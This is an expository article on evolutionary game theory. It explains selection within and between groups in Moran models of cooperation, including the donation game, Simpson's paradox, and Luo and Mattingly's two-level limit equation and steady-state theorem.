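# Selection within and between groups in Moran models of cooperation

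## Groups, social dilemmas and the Moran process

Many organisms live in groups in which some members do work that benefits everyone nearby but reduces their own reproduction. Certain yeast cells, for instance, make invertase, an enzyme that breaks complex sugars into simpler ones, and neighbouring cells that make no enzyme feed on the result. Evolutionary game theorists, who treat reproduction as the payoff of a game, call members that do such work cooperators and those that don't defectors. Within a mixed group, defectors reproduce faster because they share the benefit without doing the work.

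Selection can therefore favor defectors and cooperators at the same time, because defectors outbreed cooperators inside each group, while groups with more cooperators outgrow or displace groups with fewer. One family of models combines both effects in a single random process to determine when cooperators die out, take over, or coexist with defectors. These models extend the Moran process, a model of births and deaths in a single population that the statistician Patrick Moran proposed in 1958.

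### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

The models represent social life as encounters between two individuals. Each individual is a cooperator or a defector for life, and its offspring inherit its type. Two cooperators each receive a payoff R, the reward for mutual cooperation, and two defectors each receive P, the punishment for mutual defection. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector receives T, the temptation to defect, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff.

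| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator receives | R | S |
| A defector receives | T | P |

*The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) defines a Prisoner's Dilemma in the usual way, as any such game with T > R > P > S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, a player does better by defecting, whether the partner cooperates or defects. But R exceeds P, so two cooperators do better than two defectors. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interest are social dilemmas.

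The donation game is the simplest Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, where b is larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. The payoffs are therefore R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The running example uses b = 3 and c = 1, which gives R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0.

In a large group where everyone meets everyone, the group composition x is the fraction of members who are cooperators. Each member receives 3x on average from cooperators, and each cooperator also loses 1. A defector's average payoff is therefore 3x and a cooperator's is 3x − 1. If reproduction rates equal payoffs, the defector's rate exceeds the cooperator's by exactly 1 at every composition. This gap is the individual advantage, π(x). The average payoff across the group is 2x, which rises from 0 in a group of defectors to 2 in a group of cooperators.

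Traulsen and Hauert (2008) point out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that a gap that is the same at every composition is a peculiarity of the donation game. In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, π(x) changes with x but is always positive. The gap is also slightly wider in small groups, because a cooperator never receives its own gift. In a group of n individuals it is c + b/(n − 1), or about 1.33 for a group of ten in the running example.

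### The Moran process in one group

The model needs a rule that turns payoff into fitness, meaning an individual's relative chance of reproducing. A common choice is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 everyone has the same fitness, and payoffs matter more as w increases. Fitness has to stay positive, so negative payoffs limit how large w can be. In the running example, a cooperator among defectors has payoff −1, so w must be below one half.

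Each step of the Moran process consists of one birth and one death. One individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces one offspring of its own type. The offspring then replaces a member of the group chosen uniformly at random, possibly its parent. The group size therefore stays constant, and the number of defectors changes by at most one per step. Without mutation, a type that has disappeared cannot return, so eventually every individual is of one type, an outcome called takeover or fixation.

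How likely is a single mutant to take over? Suppose that j of the n individuals are defectors, with fitness r relative to a cooperator's fitness of 1. The number of defectors rises by one if a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies, and falls by one in the opposite case:

chance of a rise = [rj / (rj + n − j)] × [(n − j)/n]

chance of a fall = [(n − j) / (rj + n − j)] × [j/n]

Dividing the second line by the first leaves 1/r, whatever j is. This is what makes the problem easy. Write φ(j) for the probability that j defectors end up with the whole group, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(n) = 1. The value φ(j) must equal the average of φ over the places where the next step can lead. Rearranging that condition, as Traulsen and Hauert do for birth-death processes in general, gives

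φ(j + 1) − φ(j) = (1/r) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)].

Every additional defector thus adds 1/r times as much to the chance of takeover as the one before. The n increments add up to 1, and the first of them is φ(1), the fixation probability of one mutant:

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rⁿ⁻¹) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rⁿ).

If r = 1, the sum in the middle has n terms equal to 1, so the probability is 1/n. Each individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole group.

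In a group of nine cooperators and one defector with relative fitness 1.1, the number of defectors rises to two in the first step with probability 0.098, falls to zero with probability 0.089, and stays the same in the remaining 81 per cent of cases. The formula gives the defector a fixation probability of 0.0909/0.6145, or about 0.148, compared with 0.1 for a mutant with no advantage. Despite its advantage, the defector fails to take over about 85 times in 100. A lone cooperator among nine defectors has relative fitness 1/1.1 and a fixation probability of about 0.063.

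Traulsen and Hauert also describe a version in which fitness is an exponential function of payoff, e raised to the power w × payoff. A constant payoff gap then produces a constant fitness ratio. In the running example, with a group of ten, an intensity w of about 0.07 gives the defector a relative fitness of 1.1 at every composition.

Cooperators can take over small groups by chance but almost never take over large ones. In a group of 100, the same defector takes over with probability 0.091, about nine times the neutral value of 0.01, while a lone cooperator does so with a probability of about seven in a million.

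### The replicator equation

In a very large population the random ups and downs nearly cancel, and a differential equation describes what remains. This is the replicator equation, under which a type spreads if its payoff is above the population's average and declines if it is below. For cooperators and defectors it reads

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) π(x).

The factor x(1 − x) is largest in an even mixture and zero when only one type is present, since composition changes only when one type replaces the other. In the donation game π(x) is simply c, and the equation has an exact solution:

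x(t) = x(0) / [x(0) + (1 − x(0)) eᶜᵗ].

With c = 1, cooperators fall from 80 per cent of the population to 50 per cent after 1.4 units of time and to under 3 per cent after 5. The size of the benefit b does not affect this decline inside a single large population, because cooperators help both types equally.

Traulsen and Hauert derive the equation from the random process by letting the population size go to infinity. The average change per step remains, while the fluctuations shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the population size. To illustrate this, they simulate a closely related process, in which individuals copy one another, for a game in which one type always does better. Separate runs soon drift far apart with 100 individuals, but the spread is barely visible with 10,000.

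Strictly, the Moran process leads to a version of the replicator equation in which the right-hand side is divided by average fitness. *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) notes that this version is equivalent to the standard one when selection is weak. In *Scaling Limits for Moran Processes on Metric Strategy Spaces*, Almi, Durastanti and colleagues (2026) prove that the limit depends on how the selection intensity w shrinks as the population grows. If w times the population size still goes to infinity, the limit is the replicator equation. If that product approaches a fixed number, a term for random drift stays in the equation however large the population becomes.

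### Falling in every group, rising overall

So far there has been one group, and cooperators lose in it. With two groups the arithmetic can come out differently. Let each group have ten members, the first with 8 cooperators and the second with 2. In the first group, where help is plentiful, cooperators multiply by 1.8 and defectors by 2. In the second, cooperators multiply by 0.9 and defectors by 1.1. (Read the fractions below as averages over many groups of the same kind.)

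| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 → 14.4 | 2 → 4 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Second group | 2 → 1.8 | 8 → 8.8 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Both together | 10 → 16.2 | 10 → 12.8 | 0.50 → 0.56 |

The cooperators' share falls in each group but rises in the total population. Most cooperators live in the group that grows fast and most defectors in the group that hardly grows, so the average cooperator leaves 1.62 descendants and the average defector 1.28. This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Wilson (1989) built a similar example in *Levels of Selection* directly from a donation game, with two groups of 100 in which each altruist gives up one offspring so that a random group member gains five. The altruists' share falls from 0.20 to 0.184 in one group and from 0.80 to 0.787 in the other, but rises from 0.50 to 0.516 overall.

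It is possible to measure the two effects separately. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, use an identity for groups of equal starting size:

average growth × change in overall share = covariance of growth and initial share + average of (growth × change in share within the group).

The covariance measures how much groups with more cooperators tend to grow more. In the example with groups of ten, it is 0.117. The last term, the loss inside groups, is −0.032. Their sum is 0.085, and dividing by the average growth factor of 1.45 gives a rise of 0.059, from 0.50 to about 0.56.

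The overall rise in cooperators after one such round does not last if the two groups stay separate and the same multipliers apply every round. The overall share of cooperators keeps rising for a while and reaches 0.66 after five rounds. By then the first group contains 94 per cent of all individuals, so its faster growth can add little more to the overall share, while the ratio of cooperators to defectors inside it still falls by a tenth every round. The overall share drops below one half in round fourteen and is 0.33 after twenty. Keeping the multipliers fixed favours the cooperators, because a group should grow more slowly as it loses them. Fletcher and Zwick (2000) saw the same effect in simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and wrote that the overall rise happens "at least transiently".

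Cooperators gain from differences between groups, but those differences disappear unless something renews them. In Wilson's account, members of different groups must either mix at some stage or compete to found new groups; otherwise, adding the groups together has no biological meaning.

Chuang and colleagues tested the renewal of differences between groups in *Escherichia coli*. They engineered one strain to produce a signalling molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it reaches, and a second strain that responds to the molecule without making it. Non-producers grew faster within mixed cultures, but cultures with more producers grew larger. When they pooled ten mixtures of different composition, the overall share of producers rose by an average of 0.105 across 19 trials. They then diluted the bacteria so heavily that only a few cells founded each new culture, which made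 the cultures differ by chance, and pooled them again after growth. After several rounds, producers had risen from 10 per cent of the population to more than 95 per cent.

That is strong evidence that regrouping can sustain the effect, at least under a schedule the experimenters controlled. Timing also mattered, because if the cultures had kept growing until growth stopped by itself, groups with few producers would have caught up in size and the advantage would have disappeared.

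### From the group selection controversy to explicit rates

Biologists argued about this balance long before they had models of both levels. Until the 1960s many of them explained animal behaviour by its benefit to the group or the species, often without asking whether selfish individuals would spread inside the group. The best-known case is V. C. Wynne-Edwards's account of how animals limit their own numbers. George Williams and John Maynard Smith criticised such explanations in the mid-1960s. Martins and Nomura (2026) recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* that Williams held that selection on individuals explained the same traits more economically, and that Maynard Smith's models suggested that group selection needs restrictive conditions, such as small groups with little migration between them. Most biologists turned to other explanations, above all kin selection, in which help goes to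 relatives who tend to carry the same genes. Group selection returned in the 1970s in a more modest form. According to Kramer and Meunier (2016) in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, researchers now accepted that selection within groups often undermines selection between them, and used models to study when selection between groups could still prevail. Part of the remaining disagreement was about terms. Wilson complained that colleagues averaged fitness across groups, as in the figures 1.62 and 1.28 above, and then called the result individual selection, although the average already includes the differences between groups. It was also ambiguous whether groups themselves reproduce. In some models they are only the setting in which individuals reproduce, whereas in others they produce new groups. Models of the second kind can give each level its own rate of reproduction, so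 that the strength of selection at the two levels can be compared numerically. Cooney traces one line of these models from Traulsen and Nowak, whose groups split on reaching a maximum size, to Luo, who gave both individuals and groups their own births and deaths. Cooney's own model replaces the fixed advantage that defectors have in Luo's with the payoffs of a game.

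## The two-level Moran process and its limiting equation

Shishi Luo's *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2013) introduced a model that applies the Moran process's rule of one death for every birth to whole groups. When a group copies itself, the copy replaces another group. In *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (2017), Luo and Mattingly proved which equation the model approaches as the number and size of groups grow.

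Their motivating example is a virus. A strain that replicates fast displaces slower strains inside an infected host, but it may make the host too ill to pass the infection on. Here the host is the group, the fast strain is the defector, and transmission to a new host is the copying of a group. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) points out that a group event can also represent one group imitating the mix of strategies in another, with no literal birth or death.

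### Births of individuals and births of groups

The population consists of m groups of n individuals each. Time is continuous, and a rate is the average number of events per unit of time. The process has four rules:

- Each cooperator reproduces at rate 1 and each defector at rate 1 + s.
- The newborn has its parent's type and replaces a random member of the same group.
- A group with k cooperators copies itself at rate w(1 + rk/n).
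- The copy has exactly the composition of the original and replaces a random group.

The number s is the defector's advantage inside a group, and r is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group. The number w says how often group events happen compared with individual ones. (In the fitness formula for a single group, w stood for the intensity of selection. Here it is only a frequency.)

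As an example, consider three groups of three individuals, with 3, 0 and 2 cooperators, where s = 0.02, w = 0.1 and r = 0.4. Individual births cannot change groups 1 and 2, because each contains only one type. In group 3, the one defector reproduces at rate 1.02 and its offspring replaces a cooperator two times in three, so the group loses a cooperator at rate 0.68. The two cooperators together reproduce at rate 2 and their offspring replace the defector one time in three, so the group gains a cooperator at rate 0.67. If the defector reproduces and a cooperator dies, and group 1 then copies itself onto group 2, the three groups have 3, 3 and 1 cooperators.

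| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 of 9 |
| After the defector's birth in group 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 9 |
| After group 1 replaces group 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 of 9 |

The defector's birth reduces the number of cooperators by one, while the copying of group 1 adds three. But group events are much rarer. At the start, the nine individuals produce about nine offspring per unit of time, while the three groups produce 0.37 copies. Group 1 copies itself at rate 0.14, and the copy replaces group 2 one time in three, so this replacement occurs at rate 0.047. The opposite event, in which group 2 replaces group 1, occurs at rate 0.033.

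Luo and Mattingly represent this process as balls in urns. Each group is a ball, placed in one of the urns numbered 0 to n according to how many cooperators it has. In the example, the balls start in urns 3, 0 and 2. The defector's birth moves a ball from urn 2 to urn 1, and copying group 1 moves a ball from urn 0 to urn 3. The advantage, as Luo explains in *Research Statement*, is that events at two scales become events at one scale, with balls moving between urns.

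An individual birth moves a ball only to a neighbouring urn, which may be empty. A group birth can move a ball any distance, but because it makes an exact copy of a group, the ball must land in an urn that already holds one. Competition between groups can therefore make more copies of existing compositions but cannot create new ones. In the bacterial experiment of Chuang and colleagues, by contrast, each regrouping produced new compositions.

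### The relative selection strength λ

Luo and Mattingly measure the balance between the two levels by a single number,

λ = wr/s.

The numerator of λ is wr, the difference between the number of copies an all-cooperator group makes per unit of time, w(1 + r), and the number an all-defector group makes, w. The denominator is s, the number of extra offspring a defector has per unit of time compared with a cooperator. In the example, wr = 0.04 and s = 0.02, so λ = 2.

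λ depends on the frequency of group events and the advantage r only through their product. If group events are ten times rarer and r is ten times larger, λ stays the same. If r is zero, λ is zero however often groups copy themselves, because copying then favours no composition over another.

In the game version of Cooney, an individual with payoff F reproduces at rate 1 + w_I F, and a group with average payoff G copies itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G G). Here w_I and w_G are the intensities of selection on individuals and on groups, and Λ is the relative frequency of group events. Cooney's relative selection strength is

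λ = Λw_G/w_I.

In the donation game it is easy to translate between the two definitions. In a large group the defector's payoff exceeds the cooperator's by c, so its reproduction rate is higher by w_I c, which takes the place of s. The average payoff rises from 0 in an all-defector group to b − c in an all-cooperator group, so Λw_G(b − c) takes the place of wr. Dividing gives

wr/s = Λw_G(b − c)/(w_I c) = (Λw_G/w_I) × (b − c)/c.

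Luo's parameter is thus Cooney's λ multiplied by (b − c)/c. For example, if b = 3, c = 1, w_I = 0.02, Λ = 0.1 and w_G = 0.2, the factor is 2, so Cooney's λ is 1 and Luo's is 2 for the same balance of selection within and between groups. Luo's parameter includes the benefit and cost of cooperation, while Cooney's leaves them in the individual advantage π(x) and the group reproduction rate G(x). The value of any threshold for λ therefore depends on which definition is used.

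In Luo's model, a cooperator reproduces at rate 1 whatever the composition of its group, but in the donation game both types reproduce faster in cooperative groups because everyone there receives more help. Since group size is constant, faster reproduction also means more deaths, and only the difference between the two types' reproduction rates determines which type tends to increase within a group.

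### Infinitely many groups

With m groups of n individuals, the state of the population is random and has many possible values. Cooney follows Luo's informal derivation and removes the randomness by letting m go to infinity, then n. The steps below use Luo's rates because they make the algebra shorter.

Let fᵢ be the fraction of groups with i cooperators. Such a group loses a cooperator when the offspring of one of its n − i defectors replaces one of its i cooperators, which happens at rate i(1 − i/n)(1 + s). It gains a cooperator at rate i(1 − i/n). Groups leave class i at these rates and enter it from classes i − 1 and i + 1 at the corresponding rates for those classes.

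For group events, the fraction fᵢ gains from copies of its own groups, at rate w(1 + ri/n)fᵢ. It loses whenever any group's copy lands on one of its groups. If x̄ is the average composition over all groups, copies appear at an average rate of w(1 + rx̄) per group, and a fraction fᵢ of them land in class i. The gain minus the loss is

w(1 + ri/n)fᵢ − w(1 + rx̄)fᵢ = wr fᵢ(i/n − x̄).

The part of the copying rate that is the same for all groups has cancelled. To write the individual events compactly, let Hᵢ = (i/n)(1 − i/n)fᵢ. Adding everything up gives

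dfᵢ/dt = n(Hᵢ₊₁ − 2Hᵢ + Hᵢ₋₁) + sn(Hᵢ₊₁ − Hᵢ) + wr fᵢ(i/n − x̄).

There is one such equation for each composition, so n + 1 in all. For groups of three and the numbers above, the fraction of all-cooperator groups obeys

df₃/dt = (2/3)f₂ + 0.04 f₃(1 − x̄).

The term (2/3)f₂ comes from groups with two cooperators that happen to lose their last defector. No individual event leads out of f₃.

For a finite number of groups, these equations give only the average change. Each event that affects fᵢ changes it by 1/m, and such events happen at a rate proportional to m. The average change per unit of time therefore does not depend on m, but the variance of the change is proportional to m × 1/m², or 1/m. With a hundred times as many groups, the random fluctuations are ten times smaller, and in the limit the fractions follow the equations exactly. The group term contains the product of fᵢ and x̄, and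 the average of a product of two fluctuating quantities generally differs from the product of their averages. This difference also disappears in the limit because the fluctuations vanish.

At finite m, the noise depends on w and r separately, not only on their product. In the variance computed by Luo and Mattingly, the contribution of group events is proportional to w/m. Frequent copying with a small advantage r is therefore noisier than rare copying with a large one, even when λ is the same.

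### Infinitely large groups

As n grows, the possible compositions i/n get closer together, and a density f(t, x) replaces the separate fractions. The share of groups with compositions between two values is the area under f between those values.

Neighbouring compositions differ by 1/n, so n(Hᵢ₊₁ − Hᵢ) becomes the slope of the function H = x(1 − x)f. The expression with three terms behaves differently. To turn Hᵢ₊₁ − 2Hᵢ + Hᵢ₋₁ into a second derivative one has to multiply it by n², but the equation has only one factor n in front. What remains is the second derivative divided by n:

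∂f/∂t = (1/n) ∂²/∂x² [x(1 − x)f] + s ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)f] + wr f(x − x̄).

The term with 1/n represents random drift, the chance changes in composition that occur because individuals reproduce and die at random. It vanishes as n goes to infinity, while the selection terms do not shrink.

In a group at composition x, about 2nx(1 − x) births per unit of time change the composition, each by 1/n up or down. If the steps had no preferred direction, their variances would add up to 2x(1 − x)/n per unit of time. The slight excess of downward steps lowers x by sx(1 − x) per unit of time, which does not depend on n. The figures below are for a group that starts with half cooperators and s = 0.02, after 5 units of time and without group events.

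| Group size n | Expected fall in x | Typical random change in x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |

In a group of 100, chance moves the composition about six times as far as selection does in this period, so the limit describes such a group poorly. Dividing the equation by s changes the coefficient of drift to 1/(ns), so the limit is accurate only when ns is large. This product is 2 for a group of 100 and 200 for a group of 10,000.

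Dropping drift and measuring time in units of 1/s leaves Luo's equation, the deterministic limit of the two-level process:

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)f] + λf(x − x̄), with λ = wr/s.

In the example, one new unit of time equals 50 old ones. In that time, an individual has about 50 offspring on average, and a group makes between 5 and 7 copies of itself, depending on its composition.

The same two steps with payoffs in the rates give Cooney's equation,

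∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x)f] + λf[G(x) − Ḡ],

where Ḡ is the average of G over all groups and one unit of time is 1/w_I. For a general game with payoffs R, S, T and P,

π(x) = P − S − (R − S − T + P)x,

G(x) = P + (S + T − 2P)x + (R − S − T + P)x².

In the donation game, R − S − T + P = 0, so π(x) = c and G(x) = (b − c)x. Dividing Cooney's equation by c then gives Luo's. In games where this sum is not zero, G(x) is quadratic in x.

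### Transport and growth

Luo's equation has one term for each level of selection. The transport term, ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)f], represents selection within groups. It moves every group towards x = 0 at speed x(1 − x), as in the replicator equation for a fixed advantage. Transport changes the compositions of groups but not their number. Groups enter an interval of compositions at its upper end and leave at its lower end, so the share of groups in the interval changes by the difference between the shares entering and leaving.

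Under the term λf(x − x̄), groups with more cooperators than average become more common and those with fewer become rarer, and the gains and losses add up to zero. Because the term includes the average x̄, the growth of each kind of group depends on the makeup of all the others. For example, the term increases the share of groups with 60 per cent cooperators when the population average is 40 per cent, but reduces it when the average is 80 per cent.

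When λ = 2, an even spread of groups over all compositions (f = 1, x̄ = 0.5) is a steady state. The groups between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9, for example, make up a tenth of the total. Groups enter this interval at x = 0.9 at rate 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and leave it at x = 0.8 at rate 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so transport lowers the interval's share by 0.07 per unit of time. The average composition in the interval is 0.85, which is 0.35 above the population average, so growth raises the share by 2 × 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.07 per unit of time. The two effects cancel here and in every other interval.

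Averaging the composition over all groups gives a simpler equation, which Luo and Mattingly use in their proofs:

dx̄/dt = λ × (variance of x among groups) − (average of x(1 − x)).

This is a continuous-time analogue of the identity that Chuang and colleagues applied to their bacteria. Group growth here is proportional to x, so the variance among groups replaces the covariance between growth and initial share. The average of x(1 − x) is the loss within groups. If all groups have the same composition, the variance is zero and cooperation declines just as it would in one large population, however large λ is. For the even spread, the variance is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/6, so x̄ stays constant at λ = 2.

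### Solving the equation by following groups

The equation looks hard to solve because the unknown density also determines x̄. Luo and Mattingly solve it by the method of characteristics, which replaces a partial differential equation with ordinary ones along suitable paths. Here each path is the history of a group with initial composition p. Along it, they track the group's present composition and its weight, meaning the share of all groups that descend from groups that started with composition p.

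The composition follows the replicator equation, whose solution for a fixed advantage of 1 is

x(t) = p/[p + (1 − p)eᵗ].

The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e in every unit of time. A group that starts with 99 per cent cooperators has a ratio of 99 to 1 and reaches an even mixture after ln 99 ≈ 4.6 units. One that starts with 99.9999 per cent takes 13.8 units. A group's composition thus depends only on its initial composition and the time elapsed, not on other groups.

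The weight grows at the relative rate λ(x(t) − x̄(t)). Adding up x(t) along the path gives −ln(1 − p + pe⁻ᵗ), so after time t the weight has been multiplied by

[1/(1 − p + pe⁻ᵗ)]^λ × K(t).

The factor K(t) contains the effect of the population average. The solution is possible because K(t) is the same for every group. One can compute the relative weights of all groups without K(t), and then choose K(t) so that the weights add up to 1. Luo and Mattingly prove that this choice is equivalent to using the correct average composition.

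Suppose a tenth of the groups start with 99 per cent cooperators, the rest start with 50 per cent, and λ = 2. In the table, "cooperative" groups are those that started at 99 per cent and their copies, and "even" groups are those that started at 50 per cent and their copies.

| Time | Composition of cooperative groups | Their share of all groups | Composition of even groups | Cooperators overall |
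|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Cooperation falls at first because most groups are even mixtures, where defectors gain fastest. It then rises as the more cooperative groups replace the others. By time 5 nearly all groups descend from the cooperative ones, so almost no differences between groups remain for group selection to act on, while defectors keep spreading inside each group. Cooperation also succeeded temporarily in the two isolated groups with fixed multipliers, and competition between groups has not prevented its decline here.

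Luo and Mattingly describe a more extreme case, in which nearly all groups consist only of defectors and a tiny fraction consist almost only of cooperators. Suppose one group in a thousand starts with 99.9999 per cent cooperators and the others start with none, again with λ = 2. The formulas give 0.1 per cent cooperators overall at the start, 98 per cent at time 10, and 0.2 per cent at time 20. Someone who stopped observing at time 10 would wrongly conclude that cooperation had won. How long the cooperators' success lasts depends on how close to x = 1 the most cooperative groups begin, and a population whose groups come arbitrarily close to x = 1 need not follow this pattern.

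For a continuous spread of groups the method works in the same way. Luo and Mattingly give the full solution for an even initial spread, which is proportional to

[e⁻ᵗ + x(1 − e⁻ᵗ)]^(λ − 2).

Both levels contribute to the exponent. Transport moves groups away from high compositions and contributes the −2, while the accumulated growth of the weights contributes λ. At λ = 2 the exponent is zero and the density stays flat, as calculated earlier. The density shifts towards all-defector groups for smaller λ and towards all-cooperator groups for larger λ. Starting from the same uniform density, the overall share of cooperators at time 5 is 0.03 without group selection, 0.19 for λ = 1, 0.50 for λ = 2 and 0.75 for λ = 4.

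In Cooney's game version, a group's path follows dx/dt = −x(1 − x)π(x), and its weight grows at the relative rate λ(G(x) − Ḡ). The same principle applies, but it gives an explicit formula only when one can solve the replicator equation explicitly for x. Cooney therefore treats special families of payoffs first and studies the steady states of more general games separately.

### The convergence theorem

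The two-step derivation assumes without proof that the limits can be taken one after the other and that the fractions fᵢ converge to a smooth density. Luo and Mattingly give a rigorous derivation for Luo's model. They keep s, r and w fixed and draw the groups' initial compositions independently from a common distribution, which approaches a limiting distribution as m and n increase. They prove that the random distribution of group compositions then converges to the solution of Luo's equation that starts from this limiting distribution.

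The convergence holds over the whole period up to any fixed time T. For any smooth function of a group's composition, the probability that its average over all groups differs noticeably from the equation's prediction at some time before T goes to zero. Both m and n must go to infinity, but they may do so in any order or proportion.

To state the result precisely, Luo and Mattingly need a form of the equation that does not require a density. In a finite population the compositions are multiples of 1/n, and even in the limit a positive share of the groups may have exactly the same composition, such as x = 1. They therefore describe the distribution through averages. Write ⟨g⟩ for the average of a smooth function g(x) over all groups. The equation becomes

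d⟨g⟩/dt = −⟨x(1 − x)g′(x)⟩ + λ(⟨xg⟩ − ⟨x⟩⟨g⟩),

and it has to hold for every g in a large class of test functions. The choice g(x) = x gives back the equation for the average composition. When there is a density, the averaged form and the partial differential equation are equivalent.

The proof first shows that the random histories cannot fluctuate too much. Individual events that change a group's composition happen at a rate of order mn, but each moves an average over groups by only about 1/(mn). Group events happen at a rate of order m, and each moves the average by at most about 1/m. The average is therefore expected to move only a little in a short time, whatever m and n are. This property, called tightness, guarantees that any sequence of ever larger populations has a convergent subsequence. The proof then shows that every possible limit must satisfy the equation, because the drift term,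 of order 1/n, and the variance of the random part, of order 1/m, both vanish as m and n grow.

The other part shows that the equation has only one solution for each starting distribution. Luo and Mattingly take two solutions with the same start and show that the distance between them grows at a rate of at most 3wr times the distance itself. The distance starts at zero, so it stays at zero by Gronwall's inequality. Since only one limit is possible, the whole sequence converges to it.

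Luo (2013), in *Probabilistic methods for multiscale evolutionary dynamics*, calls this kind of limit "propagation of chaos", a term from the theory of interacting particles. It means that, in the limit, any few groups behave independently of each other and depend on the rest of the population only through averages such as x̄.

The theorem covers a fixed individual advantage and a group reproduction rate that increases linearly with x. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) gives the corresponding limit for a general group reproduction rate, still with a fixed advantage for defectors. Cooney's derivation for games is informal, but the estimates of order 1/n and 1/m carry over because payoffs in a two-player game are bounded. Deterministic limits also exist for much more general two-level processes, such as those in Méléard and Roelly's *Evolutive two-level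 population process and large population approximations* (2013), which allow mutation and let the numbers at both levels vary. However, they say the long-term behaviour of their processes "seems very hard" to study. Luo's restrictions of constant sizes, exact copies and no mutation make an explicit solution possible.

Two assumptions in the theorem matter when applying the equation to real populations. First, selection must not weaken as the population grows. If s shrinks like 1/n and r like 1/m, with n/m approaching a constant, the limit is still random, much as Almi and colleagues found for a single population under very weak selection. Second, the time T must stay fixed as m and n increase. The finite process has no mutation, so for any given m and n it eventually reaches a state in which every individual is of one type, even where the equation predicts permanent coexistence.

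## When the two types coexist: a fixed advantage for defectors

Luo's equation, with its fixed advantage for defectors, led to two different outcomes at λ = 2. Cooperation eventually collapsed when the groups started at 99 and 50 per cent cooperators, but cooperators kept half of the population when groups started evenly spread over all compositions. Luo and Mattingly proved a theorem that explains the difference. In the long run, the outcome depends only on λ and on how many groups start very close to x = 1. (Here λ is Luo's wr/s, not Cooney's λ.)

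### The tail exponent

Let S(y) be the share of groups that start with a composition x of at least 1 − y. The tail exponent θ is the number for which S(y)/y^θ approaches a positive, finite constant C as y goes to zero, so S(y) is approximately Cy^θ when y is small. Mathematicians call θ the Hölder exponent near x = 1.

Cooney illustrates the exponent with the densities θ(1 − x)^(θ − 1), for which S(y) is exactly y^θ. If θ = 1, the density is uniform. As x approaches 1, the density grows without bound if θ is below 1 and falls to zero if θ is above 1.

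| Share of groups with at least | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent cooperators | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 99 per cent cooperators | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 99.9 per cent cooperators | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Every density with a positive, finite limit at x = 1 has θ = 1. *Multilevel mutation-selection systems and set-valued duals* (2015) restates Luo's result for starting densities that are continuous and positive at x = 1.

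*Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2021) also assigns values of the exponent θ to the two extreme cases. If a positive share of groups consists only of cooperators, θ is 0. If every group's initial share of cooperators is at most some value below 1, θ is infinite.

### The steady-state theorem

Luo and Mattingly's theorem covers four cases:

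- If any positive share of the groups starts with cooperators only, cooperators take over.
- If no group starts above some composition below 1, defectors take over, however large λ is.
- If θ is positive and finite and λ is greater than θ, the population approaches a Beta(λ − θ, θ) distribution.
- If θ is positive and finite and λ is at most θ, defectors take over.

The threshold λ* therefore equals θ in this model, whereas for general payoffs it also depends on π(x) and G(x). A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to x^(a − 1)(1 − x)^(b − 1) and mean a/(a + b).

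The first case follows from a short argument. Individual births cannot change an all-cooperator group, so the share of such groups, call it q, changes only through copying:

dq/dt = λq(1 − x̄).

The share keeps growing as long as any defectors remain. Because it can never exceed 1, the integral of 1 − x̄ over all time must be finite. Luo and Mattingly also show that x̄ can fall at a rate of at most 1 and rise at a rate of at most λ. Therefore 1 − x̄ can't keep rising in ever shorter bursts, and it must go to zero. The process can be quick. If one group in a million consists only of cooperators, the rest only of defectors, and λ = 2, the two kinds of group are equally common after 6.9 units of time.

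In the second case, the most cooperative group follows the replicator equation towards x = 0, and copying never produces a group more cooperative than those that already exist. Any population with a finite number of different starting compositions, all below 1, belongs to this case, which is why cooperation had to collapse in the example with groups at 99 and 50 per cent.

### Why the threshold is λ = θ

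The ratio of cooperators to defectors in a mixed group shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time, so a group that still has a majority of cooperators at time t must have started within 1/(1 + eᵗ) of x = 1. For large t this distance is about e⁻ᵗ, and the share of groups that started that close is about Ce^(−θt).

These few groups have had nearly the highest possible copying rate for most of the time. By time t, the number of groups descended from each of them has grown by a factor of order e^(λt) relative to the number descended from an all-defector group. Multiplying their initial share by this growth gives a quantity of order

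e^(−θt) × e^(λt) = e^((λ − θ)t).

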